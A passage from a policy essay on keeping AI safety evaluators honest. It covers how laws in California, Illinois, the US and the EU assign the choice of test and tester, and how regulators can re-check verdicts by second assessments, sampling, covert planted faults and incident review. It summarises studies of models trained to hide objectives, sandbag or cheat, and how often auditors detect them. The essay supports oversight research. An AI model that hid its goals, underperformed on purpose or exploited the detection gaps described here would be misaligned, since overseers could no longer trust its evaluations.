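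Verifiers must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising their standards and methods. By comparing each report with the last, the agency can see whether a verifier has loosened its written criterion. The comparison would not show whether a verifier had kept the same wording but interpreted it more generously.

### What an audit is worth in court

Under the final law, a court hearing a claim for harm caused by AI must treat an audit done to an identified standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore gain less from a lenient evaluator than they would have under the 2025 version, which offered immunity. If a developer has a 30% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, full immunity is worth $300 million to it. An audit that lowers the chance to 25% is worth only $50 million, and the plaintiff can still argue that the tests were too easy.

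The law refers to whether an audit was performed, not to its result. A company might therefore present an unfavourable audit as proof that it took care, but its opponents could use the same report to show that it had been warned.

The Business Software Alliance also found it unclear who decides which standards are "identified", and how. The agency no longer writes standards, but it must identify and consider existing ones. If courts also accepted methods that verifiers had proposed in their applications, a verifier could in effect write the rule that a court uses to judge the verifier's client. The agency could prevent this by publishing a dated list of identified standards.

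No developer has to use a verifier. This limits the damage a bad verifier can do, but it also lets developers that fear strict verifiers avoid them. The alliance worries instead that companies will feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves in court. Both could happen, with cautious companies paying for audits while the riskiest ones go without.

### Who sets the test and who picks the tester

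| Measure | Who sets the criterion | Who picks the evaluator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Verifier proposes; agency designates | Developer, if it wants one | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Not set; it regulates auditors' conduct | The party that commissions the audit | Became law on 9 September 2026; registration required from 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The law's requirements and the developer's own framework | Developer | Passed by the legislature; by July 2026 the governor had signalled that he would sign |
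| Federal FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer's own framework | Developer | Bill, in committee in September 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Bill sets a general standard; verifier proposes the methods | Developer, from those licensed | The same |
| White House accord | No public criterion | Companies | Voluntary pledge, signed on 29 September 2026 |

Developers can still choose their evaluators under all of these measures, so none includes the random assignment that was part of the successful arrangement in Gujarat.

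AB 1405 is SB 813's companion. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while working on its audit, which closes one of the gaps in the evaluators' own voluntary standard. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. These rules about behaviour are useful, but an auditor could obey all of them and still apply a weak test.

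An Illinois bill would require audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor would check each year whether the developer had met the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own safety framework. A company that faithfully followed a lax framework could therefore get a good report. Such audits are still useful because they make a company's promises harder to ignore. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

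Under the White House accord, no licensing body decides whether a company's outside evaluator is competent, and none can remove it for leniency.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a regulatory market. The bill was still before the House energy and commerce committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed verifier. Other large developers would need only the yearly audit against their own framework.

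The bill sets a general standard that a developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. A catastrophic risk is one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

This standard gives the verifier wide discretion. If the verifier values a model's benefits at $50 billion and the harm from a catastrophe at $1 trillion, the model passes at any risk below 5%. If it values the benefits at $25 billion, the limit falls to 2.5%. The developer will probably supply the forecast of benefits, so a verifier could become more lenient just by accepting more optimistic forecasts. The regulator could reduce this discretion by setting a maximum risk that applies however large the benefits are.

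A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Before granting a licence, the official would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate, a stronger check than SB 813 contains. At least every six months, verifiers would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. They would also have to describe any material limits on their access. These terms would make it harder for a developer to soften a finding before an official sees it.

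The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved failed to meet the standard. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer had failed to make them. This rewards verifiers for reporting problems, but it also gives them a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

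The official who has declared a plan adequate also has a reason not to revoke the licence, because the failure may show that the approval was a mistake. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on issuing and revoking licences. Ideally, the members who advise on revocation would have played no part in the original approval.

The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers are covered. Raising them makes sense because, as training gets cheaper, small developers could otherwise face rules meant for large ones. But better methods may also let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power, and only Congress could then bring that company under the law.

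### The European Commission's AI Office

The European Union gives much of this work to a public body. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, helps interpret the duties of general-purpose AI developers under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

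Many of the details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it in a process the AI Office organised, and the Commission judged it adequate. Developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such models, in addition to running their own tests. They do not need an outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

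Each exception leaves room for the developer's judgement. The developer picks the evaluator, initially decides whether two models are similarly safe, and runs the search for a qualified evaluator, which may find none. It also defines its own levels of risk and explains which ones it considers acceptable. The AI Office can challenge all of these decisions, so the strictness of the Code depends largely on how the office interprets words such as "similarly" and "qualified". The office could publish how often each developer relies on an exception and why, which would show whether the exceptions were becoming routine.

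The Commission therefore helps to shape the rules, explains them and punishes those who break them. It also wants Europe to have a strong AI industry and good trade relations with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based. These aims could make it lenient, or severe towards foreign companies that compete with European ones.

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and let the company reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. EU judges interpret the Act themselves and are not bound by the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission has less freedom than American agencies had when courts deferred to their readings of their own rules. But EU courts have traditionally been more cautious about reviewing complex technical assessments, and often look only for a manifest error.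 A judge would therefore more readily correct the Commission's reading of the law than its conclusion that a set of tests was hard enough.

A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, but neither can force the Commission to open a case.

### Testing by agreement in Britain and America

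The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by agreement with developers and cannot stop a release. Taxpayers fund them, so they do not rely on developers' fees, but they need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

This matters most when a developer changes a model shortly before release. Institute staff might find a way around a model's safeguards, and the company might reply a few days later that it has fixed the fault. The staff can confirm this only if the company gives them the fixed version and enough time to test it. Otherwise, they can either stay silent or say publicly that they could not check the fix, and risk getting less access to the next model.

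The institutes also depend on ministers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on security and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department made a similar change that June, turning the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department, but Hadfield and Clark note that it was no longer in force by January 2025.

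Elected governments are entitled to change an agency's priorities, and a new focus on security is not evidence of drift. But a minister who can change what an institute tests without passing a law can also steer it away from results that would embarrass an important company. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from a legitimate change in priorities, because an institute that stops testing for a danger publishes nothing about it.

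A short statute could reduce both kinds of dependence. It could give the institute the right to spend a fixed minimum time testing the version that a company intends to release. It could also give the director a fixed term and require ministers to set priorities only through published instructions. The institute would also need an explicit right to announce that a company had refused access or supplied a version too late to test. With these powers, it could leave enforcement to another body, which would help it keep the trust of the companies' engineers.

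### Separations worth making

Regulators and licensing agencies should start by publishing their reasons, which is the easiest safeguard to adopt. When one of them interprets a vague term, it should publish the interpretation with a date and apply any looser reading only to later models. It should also explain in a sentence or two why it closed a case without acting. Leniency mostly consists of cases that nobody brings, and a regulator that publishes only its penalties leaves no record of them.

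Separating the people who write rules from those who decide cases is worthwhile in a large agency. Staff who draft guidance meet companies often and need their cooperation, and they may want to defend rules they wrote. In many formal hearings, American law already bars staff who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it, though agency heads are exempt. An AI regulator may have only a few people who understand a given test, and splitting them into two groups could leave both without enough expertise. The regulator could instead have its technical experts advise in writing, on the record, and leave the decision to officials who neither drafted the rule nor negotiated with the company.

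Appeals protect companies better than they protect the public. Suppose a regulator wrongly fails ten models and wrongly passes ten others. The developers appeal all ten wrong fails and win half of those appeals, but nobody appeals the wrong passes. The final record then has five wrong fails and ten wrong passes, so it leans towards leniency even though the regulator was even-handed. Officials who dislike losing in court may then start to pass borderline models to avoid appeals. Companies still need a right of appeal, because a wrongly failed developer can lose a great deal. The legislature should balance that right by letting an outside body, such as a scientific panel, require a second review of a pass. Limiting the panel to a few requests a year would stop it from delaying every release.

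The agency needs the power to suspend licences, but the threat is weaker when there are few verifiers. If three verifiers serve all the developers and the agency suspends one, its clients must find another quickly or stop releasing models. Officials will hesitate to cause that, and the verifiers will know it. Smaller penalties are more believable. The agency could bar a verifier from taking new clients, remove the person who led a bad assessment, or make the verifier pay for a second verifier on its next three cases. The agency would then suspend a verifier after repeated failures, and would need a way to assign its clients to another one, because clients who chose for themselves could move from one lenient verifier to another.

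## Re-checking evaluators' verdicts

A licensing agency can suspend a lenient evaluator only if it discovers the leniency, and a pass verdict alone doesn't show whether the evaluation was careful. The agency, or anyone else who relies on the evaluator, can check the verdict in four ways.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second assessment: another team tests the same model without knowing the first verdict | A false pass, before release if there is time | Errors that both teams share | A government institute, or another evaluator that a neutral body assigns |
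| Random re-checks of past verdicts | A high rate of false passes among many verdicts | One false pass among a few verdicts | A licensing agency, or a body funded by a levy |
| Planted faults: the evaluator unknowingly examines a case with a known fault | An evaluator that passes what it should fail | Faults that nobody thought to plant | A government institute or licensing agency, with the developer's help |
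| Comparison with later incidents | False passes that led to visible harm | False passes that have done no visible harm yet | Incident investigators, regulators and insurers |

### How many verdicts to re-check

Random re-checks work well when there are many verdicts. If one pass in ten is false and a re-check always recognises a false pass, re-checking 15 passes at random finds at least one false pass about 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The re-checks in Gujarat could rely on sampling because auditors were taking many readings at hundreds of plants.

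Suppose an AI evaluator issues 12 verdicts a year, one of which is a false pass. If the agency re-checks three of them at random, it has a 25% chance of finding the false pass. It would have to re-check 11 to have at least a 90% chance of finding it. If the agency re-checked three a year and there was one false pass every year, it would have a 68% chance of catching at least one in four years, by which time most of the models would be obsolete.

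The agency is more likely to find the false pass if it re-checks the verdicts that were closest to the pass mark. If there is a 75% chance that the false pass is among the four closest verdicts, re-checking three of those four finds it 56% of the time. But an evaluator that knew this could describe its doubtful passes as clear ones, so the agency should still choose some re-checks at random.

In practice, re-checks also miss some false passes. If a re-check catches only 70% of them, the 79% falls to 66% and the 25% to about 18%. When there are few verdicts and a false pass could be catastrophic, it makes more sense to pay for a second assessment of every verdict. Sampling is still good enough for minor updates to models that have already had two full assessments.

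### Running a second assessment

The second team needs the same access and time as the first, or their verdicts may differ only because their resources did. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could use this kind of repeat audit to inspect auditors. Developers have not widely committed to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one company 10% on this point because its framework never mentions having outsiders replicate its evaluations.

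A second team will also make mistakes. Suppose it reassesses 100 passes, ten of which are false. If it catches seven of the false passes but wrongly fails 5% of the 90 correct ones, it will fail 11 or 12 models, and about four in ten of those failures will be wrong. A disagreement should therefore delay the release while the two teams compare their work, but it should not automatically overturn the first verdict.

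In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government institutes compared their results from testing Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, on school mathematics problems (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes then shared their code and output logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and different rules for reading them. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two. None of the institutes had anything to gain from a high or low score, but someone who saw only the original scores could easily have mistaken the difference for bias.

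Asking the same evaluator to repeat its work is a poor way to check its verdicts, because it can make the same mistake each time. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two automatic evaluators reached the same verdict on only 56.2% of the cases, although one of them, an AI judge, repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time.

### The hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known planted-fault test in AI. The researchers trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then asked four teams that did not know the goal to investigate the model. Three teams found it, according to Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment*, using methods that included studying the model's internal activity, manipulating its prompts and analysing its training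 data.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed. Because only one team was limited to queries, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky, the experiment cannot show that access made the difference.

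In later experiments, Goyal and colleagues varied access, queries and computing power separately and found that the importance of access depended on the task. Access mattered most for catching a developer that passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. More queries and computing power helped more than access did in measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. The models in both experiments were small, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. But they suggest that a re-checker with limited access could compensate on some tasks by using more queries and computing power.

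Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* says that people cannot replay a game of this kind once they know the answer, and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can repeat the game many times. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings found it 42% of the time.

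*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty to a country. The AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. An agency that plants a fault therefore has to find out how hard that fault is to detect before blaming an evaluator for missing it.

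The 2025 game included no healthy models, so an evaluator that suspected every model would have been right every time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added healthy models in an exercise led by the UK's AI Security Institute. A team received five models and had to say which were hiding their abilities. Two were, and the other three were decoys, some with odd but harmless habits. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three decoys and recommended releasing only one model, which was hiding its abilities. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

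These people were capable and had no reason to be lenient, so a missed fault on its own is weak evidence of leniency. Taylor and colleagues also warn that one team and a few models are not enough to establish a detection rate.

### Planting a fault without telling the evaluator

The players in these games knew they were playing and had no client to please, so the games tested skill. A test for leniency requires the evaluator to believe that the case is real, as the ethics boards did when GAO sent them its fictitious device.

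*§ 51.363 Quality assurance*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires vehicle inspection programmes to test their stations routinely by sending in covert vehicles "set to fail", with a full range of faults. The programmes must also have enough cars and undercover auditors to rotate them, so that stations do not learn to recognise either.

An agency could run the AI version in four steps.

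1. The agency and two or three people at the developer choose a fault, and the agency lodges a sealed, dated description with a third party. Without that record, a developer whose model really was faulty could later claim that the fault was planted.
2. The evaluator tests the faulty model as if it were an ordinary candidate for release.
3. After the verdict, the agency opens the record, tells the evaluator and pays for its time. The developer deletes the model.
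4. Another team looks for the same fault, knowing that it is an exercise, to show how hard the fault is to find.

Tests of evaluators that review risk reports need a different kind of planted error, such as an altered table in the evidence. METR noticed that Anthropic had misreported one of 16 survey answers, and an error of that size would make a realistic test.

It is most useful to compare an evaluator's results in open and covert tests. Suppose it finds seven of ten faults when it knows it is being tested, but three of ten when it believes a client is waiting for a release. That would suggest leniency, though a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Running ten covert tests on one evaluator could also take years.

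Covert tests depend on the developer keeping them secret. A developer that likes its evaluator could warn it, and an evaluator with employee-like access may discover the plan itself. The tests will therefore work best on evaluators that see a model only through an interface, and least well on the embedded teams that know the most.

### Learning from incidents

Comparing verdicts with later incidents takes little extra work because the incidents happen anyway, but there may be very few of them. If an evaluator has wrongly passed five models and each has a 10% chance of causing a visible incident within a year, there is a 59% chance that none of them does.

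Reporting rules further limit the available evidence. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. The law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation. To learn from incidents, a regulator also needs reports of near misses, and it needs the developer to preserve the model, since the outside investigators of the breach could not query the main model involved.

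Hindsight also makes re-checking difficult, because almost any pass looks careless after a disaster. The regulator could remove the outcome from the evaluator's file, mix the file with others on models that caused no trouble, and ask experts which passes were poorly supported. If the experts cannot pick out the file, the evaluator may have been unlucky, or the accepted methods may be too weak to reveal the danger.

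### Leniency, weak methods and honest disagreement

When a re-check contradicts a verdict, the two teams can start by exchanging code and logs, as the three institutes did, which often reveals a difference in method. Each team can then apply the other's pass criterion to its own data. If the verdicts swap, the teams disagree about the criterion rather than the model. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the AI research threshold was largely of this kind.

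The remaining errors may be due to weak methods or to leniency, and their direction helps to tell which. Suppose second assessments contradict an evaluator 12 times. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the evaluator would be the more lenient party in at least seven of the 12 cases 39% of the time, so a count of seven is consistent with weak methods. The chance of at least ten is only about 2%, so a count of ten suggests a bias toward leniency.

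Weak methods can produce scattered errors because the results of AI tests depend heavily on details. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had one AI model try to provoke others into cheating on coding tasks, and scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditing model records of the target's earlier behaviour, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 for one pair of models. Most of the effect remained when they supplied only a short summary of a related test. Giving the auditing model a real codebase lowered the score for some pairs. An evaluator could make any of these choices without knowing which way it would shift the verdict.

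But weak methods can also err in one direction. In the 2024 exercise, the American institute spent extra time on its prompts for a reading test and scored 82.7, while the British institute used basic instructions and scored 73.3. On a test for a dangerous ability, the team that puts in less effort gets lower scores and so passes more models, even if it isn't trying to please anyone.

Two further comparisons can separate laziness from leniency. The first uses tests that a model or safeguard needs a *high* score to pass, such as one requiring a monitoring system to catch 95% of planted attacks. Sloppy work on these tests would tend to lower the score and cause wrongful fails, whereas a lenient evaluator would still lean towards a pass. The second compares an evaluator's errors across clients. An incompetent evaluator should be about equally bad with all of them, while one that favours the companies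 it depends on should make most of its lenient errors with those companies. Neither comparison shows whether the leniency is deliberate.

### What a public log must contain

Outsiders can make these comparisons only if evaluators publish their verdicts in a consistent form. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they described the work. The reports averaged 1.25 on what was evaluated, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Readers need the last two details to tell a lenient evaluator from a poorly equipped one.

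| Entry in the log | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| The pass criterion, its date, and who proposed each change | Whether the criterion loosened before a particular release |
| The result the tests alone would give, and any adjustment | How large the adjustments are and whom they favour |
| Every verdict, including fails, waivers and assessments that ended early | Whether worrying cases disappear |
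| Access, working days, effort, and who chose and paid the evaluator | Whether poor conditions explain an error |
| Dissents, with reasons but without names | Whether close calls always go the same way |
| Later re-checks, covert tests and incidents | How many passes turned out to be false |

Vehicle inspection again offers a precedent. eCFR's *§ 51.366 Data analysis and reporting* requires each programme to report every year how many covert tests ended in a false pass, how many inspectors it suspended as a result, and how many vehicles failed at first but later passed or got a waiver.

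Some entries will contain secrets. The evaluator can publish a short version and give the full one to the re-checker on the same day, so that nobody can rewrite it after an incident. In a team of four, colleagues and the client can guess who dissented, so the team could better protect anonymity by publishing its dissents in one batch each year. A common format would also let researchers pool verdicts. Six evaluators with 12 verdicts each produce 72 a year, enough to show a pattern across the field that no single record could.

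### Who checks the re-checker

A re-checker can also become biased, either by growing friendly with the evaluators it inspects or by looking for faults to justify its budget. The vehicle rules address this risk: "Auditors shall themselves be audited at least once annually."

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. They would protect it from capture by giving it several sources of funding and putting many people from outside the AI and auditing industries on its board. Several governments would have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control it.

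The body that re-checks evaluators' verdicts would need checking as well, but the checks can take less work at each level. The agency or a university could slip a few old files into its pile, some known to be sound and some known to be faulty. This takes days, whereas a new assessment of a model takes weeks. Automating the re-checks would save more time, but in joint tests reported by UK AISI, AI judges often disagreed with human reviewers and could not yet reliably replace them.

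The public log should include the re-checker's verdicts and the evaluator's written reply to each one. Nobody had to answer the rating agency's surveillance analysts. A fixed deadline for replies, perhaps 30 days, would make re-checks harder to ignore, and anyone who found a reply unconvincing could say so in public.
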